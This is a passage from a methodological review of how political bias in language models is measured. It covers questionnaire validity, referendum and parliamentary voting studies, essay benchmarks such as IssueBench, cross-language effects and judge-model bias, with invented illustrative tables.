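POLI-SHIFT also shows that scores depend on the answer format. Among the open-weight models, multiple-choice and open-text scores for matching questions correlated at 0.58 and were on the same side of the midpoint in 70.6 percent of cases. An evaluator who gave one model a multiple-choice test and another an essay question could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the model or the format.

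### Why the personas keep their order

Although scores shifted between languages, the personas usually stayed in the same order. In every language, a model playing a left-wing libertarian remained closer to that corner of the political compass than to the authoritarian right. Debevc and colleagues think the models apply a broadly shared political map, while translation and the probabilities of particular words change the scores slightly.

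The gaps are large enough to explain the stable order. Gemma 3 12B scored −7.42 on the economic axis as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire, a gap of more than 14 points that a shift of 0.8 points cannot reverse.

Ordinary models are much closer together, differing by an average of 0.58 economic points per pair in English in the comparison by Levy Yeyati and colleagues. If a change of prompt shifts each model's score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.65, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.65 × √2 = 0.92. Two models 0.58 points apart then switch order about 26 percent of the time. If the prompt shifts both scores by the same amount, the order stays the same.

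The smallest Gemma model stayed near the centre with every persona, apparently because it hardly responded to the content of the questions. Without a persona, half of its answers leaned left or libertarian, as would be expected by chance, compared with about 70 percent for the largest Gemma model.

### Stable rankings and unstable positions

A January 2026 study by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, seems to contradict these results. They gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar online questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values. In a separate test with seven models and ten different instructions, differences between models accounted for 96.9 percent of the variance on the Political Compass economic axis, and the instructions for only 0.5 percent. The models' share was also above 90 percent on most other axes, but it was 73 percent on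 the SapplyValues authority scale.

The instructions had nearly the same meaning, for example "What is your view on the following proposition" and "What is your perspective on the following proposition". The rest of the prompt, including the statements and answer options, stayed the same. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the statements fixed because changing a standard questionnaire can make its scores invalid. The test therefore covers only the mildest kind of rewording. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a much larger effect when they paraphrased the statements themselves.

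A percentage of variance also depends on which models are in the sample. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on the economic scale, while the other six scored between −2.5 and −6.3, and such a wide spread makes any effect of wording look small. The conclusion still holds here because, going by the published averages, the models' share of the variance would be about 97 percent even without Grok, and each model's economic score varied between instructions with a standard deviation of only 0.12 to 0.40 points.

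Even when differences between models account for a large share of the variation in scores, a change of wording may still alter the scores and even the models' ranking. In this invented example, three models answer a questionnaire in two wordings. The second wording either shifts all three scores equally or affects each model differently.

| | First wording | New wording, equal shifts | New wording, different shifts |
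|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6.0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Model B | −4.0 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| Model C | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Variance due to the model | | 90% | 92% |
| Variance due to the wording | | 10% | 0% |
| Variance due to models reacting differently | | 0% | 8% |

If a change of wording shifts every model's score by the same amount, the evaluator can still say that model A is two points to the left of model B. But whether model C is left or right of centre depends on the wording, and none of the scores can be compared with those of voters who answered a different version.

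When rewording shifts the models' scores by different amounts, models A and B switch places, although differences between models account for an even larger share of the variance. The evaluator can then say only that both are to the left of model C. Before claiming that one model is to the left of another, evaluators should therefore compare the gap between their scores with the difference in how much rewording shifts each score.

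The POLI-SHIFT results are closer to the case in which models shift by different amounts. In multiple choice, contested terms shifted DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers almost ten times as far as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. The models also have no general ranking by susceptibility, since the multiple-choice effects of terms and premises were almost uncorrelated across the ten models (about −0.1). Qwen 3.6 27B, for example, had the largest premise effect but the smallest term effect among the open-weight models.

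### Disagreement between political questionnaires

Replacing the whole questionnaire is a more drastic change than rewording it. Faulborn and colleagues ranked their 11 models once with the Political Compass and once with the World Values Survey statements. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 for economic statements and 0.60 for cultural ones. If there were no ties, 8 of the 55 pairs of models switched order on economic statements and 11 on cultural ones.

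In their example, GPT-3.5 agreed with both a Political Compass statement that people who refuse to work should not expect support and a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone. They attribute these apparently opposite answers to the statements' framing. But a person could consistently hold both views, and a tendency to agree with statements would also produce these answers.

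Sakhawat and colleagues found that economic scores on the three questionnaires were closely correlated (0.91 to 0.92). Grok 4 is the furthest right of the 26 models on all three, but it scores slightly left of centre on the Political Compass and slightly right of centre on the other two.

The social axis of the Political Compass is harder to interpret. Across the 26 models, its correlation with the SapplyValues authority scale was only 0.05, while libertarian scores correlated with culturally progressive ones at 0.64. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the axis measures cultural progressivism more than attitudes to authority.

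Their data also support another explanation, that the SapplyValues authority scale may be the exception. Models that score as more libertarian on the Political Compass also score higher on the 8Values liberty scale, with a correlation of about 0.82 in the published averages. Apart from Grok 4, which scored −4.4, all the models scored between −0.4 and 2.1 on the SapplyValues authority scale, and such small differences can easily produce a weak correlation. Testing models deliberately trained to be libertarian or authoritarian would show whether the two scales agree when attitudes to authority really differ.

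## Whether questionnaire scores predict decisions and behaviour

Two political questionnaires can rank models in almost the same order even if neither ranking matches what the models do when a user asks them to decide on a policy or write a letter. To check whether questionnaire scores predict such behaviour, researchers compare them with scores from a different kind of task.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out the standard way to make such comparisons. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same construct give closely related scores. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs are less closely related. Campbell and Fiske count agreement between methods as validity only when the methods are very different, and call agreement between very similar methods reliability.

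Every score depends partly on the construct being measured and partly on the method used to measure it. Separating the two requires measuring at least two constructs, each by at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlations between all the resulting scores.

### A small matrix

In this invented example, an evaluator measures the economic and social positions of many models with a questionnaire, essays and votes on policy proposals. Higher scores mean positions that are further right or more authoritarian. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between repeated measurements with the same method.

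| | Questionnaire, economic | Questionnaire, social | Essay, economic | Essay, social | Vote, economic | Vote, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, economic | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Questionnaire, social | 0.60 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Essay, economic | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.70) | | | |
| Essay, social | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.70) | | |
| Vote, economic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.60) | |
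| Vote, social | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.60) |

Scores from different methods correlate at 0.50 when they measure the same construct and at 0.20 when they measure different constructs. The first correlation is clearly above zero and higher than the second, as Campbell and Fiske require.

When different methods measure the same construct, their scores should correlate more strongly than scores for different constructs measured by the same method. This holds for the essays (0.40) and the votes (0.30) but not for the questionnaire, where economic and social scores correlate at 0.60. The same two constructs correlate at only 0.20 when the methods differ, and the extra 0.40 is a sign of method variance. A tendency to agree would produce it if agreeing counted as right-wing on the economic items and authoritarian on the social ones. An evaluator who had only the questionnaire would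 overestimate how closely economic and social positions are related.

Campbell and Fiske's last criterion is that the constructs correlate with each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. Testing this requires a third construct, such as attitudes to the environment, because two constructs have only one correlation between them.

A questionnaire can predict which models vote further left than others without predicting whether any of them votes left of centre, because correlations do not measure average levels.

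Real matrices often look much worse than this one. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, probably because classmates gave children they liked high ratings on everything. Each rating correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16.

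Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, object that the original criteria use correlations weakened by measurement error and include no significance tests. They instead estimate the correlations with a factor model, using data from 18,047 students. Studies of language models are far too small for this method. In a study of 25 language models, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75.

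*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the matrix to language models, with fairly good results. It measured six personality traits of simulated users by several methods. On its main dataset, the average correlation between different methods' measurements of the same trait was 0.73, and 68 percent of the tests met the first three criteria together. The models were playing different characters, though, which makes high correlations easier to get.

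Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave 41 models three questionnaires that share no sentences. The questionnaires measure two constructs, how readily a model claims experiences such as distress and how far it describes a warm and meaningful inner life. Scores for the same construct correlated at 0.84 and scores for different constructs at 0.27. But all three questionnaires ask models to describe themselves, so the agreement between them is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to validity.

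### Swiss questionnaire answers and referendum votes

Barmettler's Swiss study compares Smartvote answers with decisions on real proposals. He gave the 66 models the questions in German, with the arguments for and against each proposal, and analysed 67 of the 75 questions. All the models scored centre-left, and they varied less on the left-right dimension than the politicians within four of the six main parties.

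Barmettler then asked nine flagship models to vote Yes or No on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and gave them the official information booklets in German, French, Italian or Romansh, at three levels of detail. The main analysis uses the short German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote in 98 percent of these cases, which left eight models.

On Smartvote, a model's agreement with a party is

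agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

On the referendums, a model's agreement with a party is the percentage of its votes that match the party's official recommendation. For each model, Barmettler ordered the parties from left to right and correlated their positions with the model's agreement with them. A negative correlation means that the model agrees more with the left. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, and it was higher on the referendums for all eight models (p = 0.008).

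Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and with the Greens by 33, but agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only 6. Five of the eight models now agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. A model's left-right position on Smartvote also did not predict whether its votes were closer to the Social Democrats or to the right-wing SVP (rank correlation −0.25, p = 0.55).

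The shift in average agreement is much better evidence than the lack of a correlation. With eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of −0.25 runs from about −0.8 to +0.6, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible. The models' Smartvote positions were also very similar, which makes any correlation with their votes hard to detect.

The difference between the two answer formats is another difficulty. If a model answers "rather yes" (75) and a party "rather no" (25), their agreement is 75 percent on Smartvote but zero in a yes-or-no vote. In principle, this difference can change which party agrees more with the model, although Barmettler says it can only lower agreement in general. Suppose a model always answers 75, party A always answers 25, and party B answers 100 to half the questions and 0 to the other half. On the four-point scale, the model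 agrees more with party A (75 percent) than with party B (69 percent). In a yes-or-no vote, it never agrees with party A and agrees with party B half the time.

This probably does not explain the Swiss result. The Smartvote formula favours parties with moderate answers, so it should have raised agreement with the centre on the questionnaire, not on the referendums. Barmettler could check this without new model responses by converting the existing Smartvote answers to yes or no and recalculating the agreement.

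The models may also have memorised the results. Each prompt contained the referendum's title and date, and GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome 97.9 percent of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement for referendums held after a model's release. But only eight were held after the release of Llama 4 Maverick, for example, and its agreement fell from 75 to 62.5 percent, a drop equivalent to one vote.

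Switzerland's centrist parties are usually on the winning side, so memorised vote results could explain why the models agree with particular parties, although he argues that they would not. A model that repeated every result would agree with each party as often as that party won. Comparing the real models with this hypothetical one would show how much of the shift memorisation could explain.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models support progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete drawbacks. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals matches their recommendations less often. This fits Grok, which almost always voted No, and Mistral Large, which voted No on 40 of the 48 proposals. The other six models voted Yes about as often as No, so general caution is a less obvious explanation for them.

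The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages, excluding refusals, and how often it voted Yes in each one.

| | Same answer in all languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
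| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Grok's consistency partly reflects how rarely it votes Yes. A model that voted at random with Grok's Yes rates would give the same answer in all four languages 61 percent of the time.

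Mistral Large rejected most proposals in German. Given the same proposals in Romansh, it refused to answer 42 percent and accepted most of the rest. Even if every refusal counted as No, it would have voted Yes about 48 percent of the time in Romansh. A real aversion to change should not depend this much on the language, so its German votes look more like a response style.

### Votes in three parliaments

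Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used far more decisions and got a different result. They asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. The prompt included each motion's proposed action but not the reasons for it. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones.

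Models therefore do not always take more centrist positions on concrete proposals. The studies' results may differ for several reasons. Chen and colleagues tested older and mostly small models, like Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Barmettler tested flagship models from 2025 and 2026. Many parliamentary motions only express a view or ask the government to act, whereas Swiss referendums are binding. Models are also less likely to have memorised the results of thousands of obscure motions than those of referendums.

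Response style could also affect how often a model agrees with each party. A model that always votes in favour agrees most with whichever party supports the most motions. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones, such a model would look left-wing. Agreement rates are easier to interpret when compared with those of two imaginary voters, one that always votes for and one that always votes against.

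Chen and colleagues also estimated the models' political positions. They built a formula that used parties' votes to predict the positions political scientists had given them in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, then applied it to the models' votes. On the social axis, the Dutch progressive parties scored around 1 to 2 and the models around 5 to 6, close to moderate and mildly traditional parties. Yet the models' votes matched those of left-progressive parties most often. This may be because the formula tends to place voters near the middle when their votes have little to do with party politics, so inconsistent voting can look like moderation.

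In another experiment, the researchers attributed the same motions to different parties. Their index is the change in the percentage of motions a model supports when the prompt names a party. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions without a party name and 48 when the prompt attributes them to the far-right party Vox, the index is −12. Support fell most consistently for motions attributed to right-wing parties, especially with GPT-4o mini. The motions are otherwise identical, so the label must cause the change. A questionnaire that names no parties cannot detect this behaviour.

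Chen and colleagues note that their results agree with earlier studies based on voting advice questionnaires, which also found that models lean left. The results agree about how models lean on average, but convergent validity would require the same models to complete both the questionnaire and the voting task, and those furthest left on the questionnaire to also vote furthest left.

### Attitude scales and ordinary tasks

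Most evidence on whether self-reports predict behaviour comes from outside party politics. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established scales for sexism, racism and moral values. They compared each scale with a task:

- **Sexism:** how far reference letters for men and women differ in their use of stereotypical words.
- **Racism:** whether a model recommends better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users.
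- **Moral values:** whether advice on everyday dilemmas favours values such as care or authority.

The scales correlated with each other as theory predicts. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, benevolent sexism with respect for authority at 0.43, and hostile sexism with fairness at −0.37. But none predicted behaviour well. Correlations with the tasks were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored lower on these scales tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but described female candidates as warm and generous.

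Jung and colleagues treat the correlations between the scales as evidence of convergent validity. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these are correlations between different constructs measured by the same method, the kind most affected by method variance. A model that has learned to reject offensive statements would score low on both sexism and racism, however it behaves on other tasks.

The negative correlations may partly reflect differences in the models' ability. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but treat white and Black users more differently. A small model that chooses neighbourhoods almost at random treats everyone alike, but it isn't fair in any useful sense. Each construct also had only one task, and a model can reject the statement that women are too easily offended and still use "warm" more often for women than for men.

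*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests whether these scales fail to predict behavior because they were made for people. For the paper, Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The models' answers formed five stable factors. He then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three judge models rated all of them on the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

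The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, while human ratings and judge models correlated at 0.51. Unreliable ratings explain only part of this gap. Even if two measures reflect exactly the same construct, the highest correlation to expect is

ceiling = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The self-reports were almost perfectly reliable, but the human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of 0.31, which limited the correlation between the two to about 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, or 71 percent of that limit, although its confidence interval includes zero. For guardedness, or how cautious a model is, the limit was almost 0.8 and the observed correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 was far less guarded than the average model according to its self-reports, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

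Judge models can make self-reports look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04), without a correction for multiple tests. An evaluator who validates a political questionnaire against essays should have people rate some of the essays.

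In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) examined values and personality in eight open models. For each of 104 real user queries, they calculated how likely each model was to produce each of five possible responses, rather than collecting free answers. Earlier work had used ratings from 681 people to link many of these responses to particular values or traits, so they could use the likelihoods to rank the values and traits.

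| Comparison within each model | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two Schwartz value questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Value questionnaires and likely responses | 0.31 and 0.28 |
| Two Big Five questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Big Five questionnaires and likely responses | 0.26 and 0.11 |

The researchers attribute the gap partly to how obvious it is what the questions measure. Models could usually identify which value or trait a questionnaire item measures, but hardly ever which one a realistic response expresses. When the researchers rewrote the personality items to make the trait less obvious, for example replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps conversations going, the share of variance that the traits explained fell from 49 to 24 percent. For values it fell from 53 to 43 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Political statements about taxes or abortion are at least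 as easy to recognise as personality or value items.

However, the behavioural measure is weak. Responses linked to the same value were no more similar in probability than randomly grouped ones. The probability of a text also depends on its style and length, which may obscure any effect of values, and a measure this noisy cannot correlate strongly with any other measure. The responses have some validity for people, since participants' questionnaire scores predicted which responses they identified with.

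### When a low correlation comes from the procedure

The correlation between the values a model states and the choices it makes may depend as much on the answer options as on the model. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) compares how 24 models rank 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers.

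Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas pushed the correlation close to zero or below for many models, because they rarely chose a side and the few choices they made gave no stable ranking. Similarly, a model with no stable position on most referendums still has to vote Yes or No, and those arbitrary votes can hide a relationship that exists on the issues where it does have one. Asking each question several times and comparing only the issues on which the model answers consistently would help reveal that relationship.

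### Stated principles and applied choices as separate constructs

Questionnaire scores and decisions can correlate weakly even if neither measure is wrong, because supporting a principle and choosing a policy may be different constructs. For example, a person can believe in higher taxes on the rich and still vote against a badly drafted tax bill. Campbell and Fiske acknowledge that a response style one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure, and Marsh and colleagues recommend treating the method itself as a possible subject of research.

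In research on people, a questionnaire can be a better measure than a task. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted related outcomes better than a behavioural task did among pupils in low-income French schools. One reason it cites for disagreement between the two is that questionnaires ask about typical behaviour, while a task records a single performance. A model's vote on one bill has the same limitation. Another reason, given in *Same same, but different*, a study of cognitive biases, is that describing oneself and performing a task involve different processes.

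When a model votes in a prompt, it writes one word and the vote has no consequences, so voting on the Swiss referendums resembles answering a questionnaire more than making a real decision. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) goes further by making 20 models carry out the tasks they choose. A political equivalent would let a model choose which of two policies to write a campaign plan for, then have it write the plan.

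The idea that principles and choices are separate but stable tendencies can be tested. If it is right, two questionnaires should rank models similarly, and so should two sets of decisions, even if the questionnaires and decisions disagree with each other. The three questionnaires that Sakhawat and colleagues compared do rank models similarly on economic policy, with correlations above 0.9. The equivalent evidence for decisions is missing because Barmettler tested different models from Chen and colleagues.

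An evaluator could fill this gap by giving the same 50 models both the Swiss referendums and the Dutch motions. If the left-right scores from the two sets of votes correlate at 0.8 but neither correlates with Smartvote above 0.2, models have a voting tendency that the questionnaire does not detect, and users who ask for help with a ballot need to know about it. If the two sets correlate at only 0.1, a model's votes on one barely predict its votes on the other, and a general voting score would be no more useful than the questionnaire.

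## Bias in essays, code comments and code

Most people who raise political topics with a language model want practical help. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed users' messages in 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 percent of them. The broad definition included tasks such as drafting a complaint to a public agency. Of the political messages, 64.7 percent asked for information or an explanation, 13.0 percent for help with writing, and 11.8 percent for work on an existing document, such as a summary. Only 9.4 percent expressed or argued for an opinion.

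The share of political conversations ranged from 3.3 percent on public ChatGPT services to 18.7 percent among conversations that users had chosen to share. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because human coders agreed with only 77 percent of the classifier's political labels in a test set. Questionnaires and mock votes resemble little of what users ask for, and tests of written drafts come closer.

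### Essays on 212 political issues

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, built such a test from 1.77 million real user prompts. They extracted 212 political issues, such as AI regulation, and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by the issue. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This gives 212 × 3,916 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts. In their experiments, they used 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses per prompt from each of eight models.

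IssueBench covers only English and excludes prompts that mention Python or other programming terms. Its results therefore describe essays, stories, speeches and songs, but not code.

A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each text on a scale from 1 (only pro) to 5 (only con), with 3 for neutral or balanced texts and a separate label for refusals. A text that mostly favoured one side but briefly mentioned the other got a 2 or a 4. The judge was also one of the eight models tested, so it labelled its own essays.

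When the prompt named an issue neutrally, at least half of a model's responses had the same label on 156 to 180 of the 212 issues, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, that label was "neutral" on 69 of its 180 issues and pro or con on the other 111. Some of the 111 are topics such as domestic violence and racism, where few people would call a negative essay politically biased. The count also leaves out issues where a leaning is split between two labels. If 45 percent of the essays on an issue are "only pro" and 45 percent are "mostly pro", the issue is not counted, although 90 percent of the essays are favourable.

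A model's default stance also affected what it wrote when users asked for a particular side. GPT-4o-mini usually followed such instructions. It wrote consistently favourable texts on 167 positively worded issues and consistently critical ones on 197 negatively worded issues. But the more one-sidedly it favoured an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely critical text on request (a correlation of −0.65).

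The eight models wrote very similar essays. Röttger and colleagues compared the models' labels using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The largest average divergence between any two models was 0.02. This similarity is good evidence of a shared lean, but it makes the essays less useful for ranking models. It also makes it hard to test whether essay scores predict anything else, because a correlation requires scores that differ between models.

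For 20 issues, the researchers compared the models with American voters on the website iSideWith, scoring each by the share in favour minus the share against. The models' average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. This is partly a product of the scale, so the direction of the models' lean is safer to interpret than its size. A party's score combines many people, while a model's score combines many texts by one writer. A single voter with a fixed opinion always scores +1 or −1, so an ordinary Democrat would also look extreme by this measure.

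### The same essays in English and Chinese

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) adapted IssueBench to two languages. They took 30 issues about China and 30 about the United States from news articles and combined them with three framings and 100 templates in each language, which gave 36,000 prompts. Two American and two Chinese models responded to every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the responses. The table shows the percentage of favourable responses minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, calculated from the published results.

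| | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models wrote more favourably about the China issues in Chinese. On the US issues, the American models also became more favourable in Chinese, while the Chinese models became more critical.

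Averaged over all issues, the prompt's language had a slightly larger effect than the developer's country (a divergence of 0.066 compared with 0.056). Language mattered more for China's handling of Covid-19, Xi Jinping's approach to governance and Chinese foreign influence campaigns. The developer's country mattered more for China's control over Tibet, American influence in Latin America and the American approach to pandemics.

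These results need careful interpretation because a favourable text does not always favour the same country. For example, one of the US issues is stronger cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and an essay in favour of that is not pro-American.

The direction of translation is a bigger problem. Lim and Röttger took the China issues from American news and translated them into Chinese, and took the US issues from Chinese news and translated them into English. The larger language effect on China issues could therefore come partly from translating out of English. For example, "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation in English, but the Chinese version can also mean a campaign to increase China's influence abroad, which sounds more harmless. This issue had one of the largest language effects in the study. Taking issues about both countries from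 news in both languages would separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the translation direction.

The judge, Gemini, could also have contributed. If it read all Chinese texts as more favourable, it would raise every Chinese score in the table. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 became less favourable to the US issues in Chinese. But on those issues, all four models got more "only pro" and fewer "mostly pro" labels in Chinese. Either the models hedge less in Chinese, or the judge misses some of their hedges.

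### The judge as a second instrument

An essay test depends on both its prompts and its scorer, and either can work differently in another language, whereas a multiple-choice test depends only on its questionnaire.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight automated evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four were judge models that rated answers from 1 to 5, and their average ratings differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less training text generally scored higher. The judges rated quality, so their ratings do not show in which direction a judge of political stance would err. On IssueBench's scale, an error of half a point would be half the distance between "neutral" and "mostly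 pro".

Researchers commonly validate an evaluator by checking whether it scores the better of two answers higher, but this check does not detect a shift in scores between languages. One evaluator in the study chose correctly in 93 percent of English pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian pairs. With the same cut-off for both languages, it accepted 23 percent of the English answers and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. It ranked the answers similarly in both languages, but its scores had a different baseline in each, like unequal intercepts in a factor model.

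The evaluators tended to give higher scores when they were less certain. Language still affected the scores after Zhou and colleagues controlled for uncertainty, so leaving out difficult texts would not fully remove its effect. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that judge models rated parallel texts inconsistently, especially in languages with little training data.

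Lim and Röttger tested their judge on 250 human-labelled texts in each language. Its F1 score was 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese. This is reassuring, but a judge can be equally accurate in two languages and still bias the comparison between them. If a judge labels 80 percent of texts correctly in each language, but its errors are always one point too high in English and one point too low in Chinese, equivalent texts will score 0.4 points lower on average in Chinese.

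The choice of judge may also affect the comparison. With the labels merged into pro, neutral and con, Grok 3 mini had an F1 score of 0.90 in English and 0.71 in Chinese. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 0.72 in English and 0.82 in Chinese. The confidence intervals overlap, so 250 texts per language are too few to establish which judges are more accurate in one language than in the other.

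A judge's accuracy may also vary by genre within a single language. IssueBench includes prompts for academic papers, film scripts and a "very bad and chaotic rap". A judge that labels papers correctly might take a sarcastic song literally, and 500 labelled texts contain few examples of any unusual genre. Weeber and colleagues used the same judge model with a similar prompt to classify other political texts, and relied on the earlier human validation. That validation covered only English responses to writing requests, so it is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy on other kinds of text.

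### Testing a judge with matched texts

An evaluator can test a judge for differential item functioning (DIF) by comparing texts that take the same position, which play the part of the matched respondents. The test has three steps:

1. The evaluator collects texts that cover the same policies and the full range of positions in every language and genre.
2. Several bilingual people label the texts without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge scored them.
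3. The judge scores all the texts, and the evaluator compares its average scores for texts with the same human label.

The following results are invented.

| Human label | English essays | Spanish essays | English code comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mostly pro) | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 (neutral) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 (mostly con) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The judge scores Spanish essays 0.3 points lower than English ones at every position. This is uniform differential item functioning (DIF), and the evaluator could correct it by adding 0.3 to every Spanish score. The judge scores code comments closer to neutral on both sides. Adding a constant would not help there, because one step in the human labels changes the judge's score by 0.9 points for essays but only 0.4 for comments.

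If scores for texts with the same label have a standard deviation of 0.6, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points requires

n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.6 / 0.2)² ≈ 141

texts per language. Lim and Röttger's 500 labelled texts would already allow a rough version of the test. For each human label, they could compare Gemini's average score in English and Chinese, although the texts differ in topic and some labels are rare.

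Parliamentary speeches could supply texts in more languages. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) uses a dataset of parallel European Parliament texts in 21 languages. If the translations are accurate, all versions of a speech should take the same position, but testing a judge on speeches would not show how it handles essays or code comments.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures whether models treat two countries differently in an international conflict, describes other useful checks. The judge was a version of Claude, and it scored no models from Anthropic, Claude's developer. The researchers also rescored the answers with a second judge, hid the names of the countries and compared the scores with human ratings. Both judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names changed the scores only slightly.

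An evaluator cannot hide the language of a text in the same way. Translating every text into English before scoring would let the judge read them all in one language, but the translation could change a text's stance.

With several judges, an evaluator can estimate each one's bias in a single statistical model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model for ratings of summaries. For texts rated on only one dimension, it simplifies to

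ln(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = θ − ρ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, and τ_c is the threshold between two neighbouring scores. For political texts, θ would be the position of the text and ρ the rater's tendency to give low scores. Suppose the thresholds on a five-point scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A text at θ = 0 then has an expected score of 3.0 from a rater with ρ = 0 and about 2.5 from a rater with ρ = 0.5.

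*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same kind of model and explains that Rasch measurement requires an instrument to work the same way whichever raters use it. An evaluator could test this across languages by estimating each judge's ρ separately in English and Spanish. But if every judge scores Spanish texts too low by the same amount, the model cannot separate this error from a real difference in the texts. Using the matched texts as anchors solves this problem, provided the human labels are right.

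### Human raters can also differ

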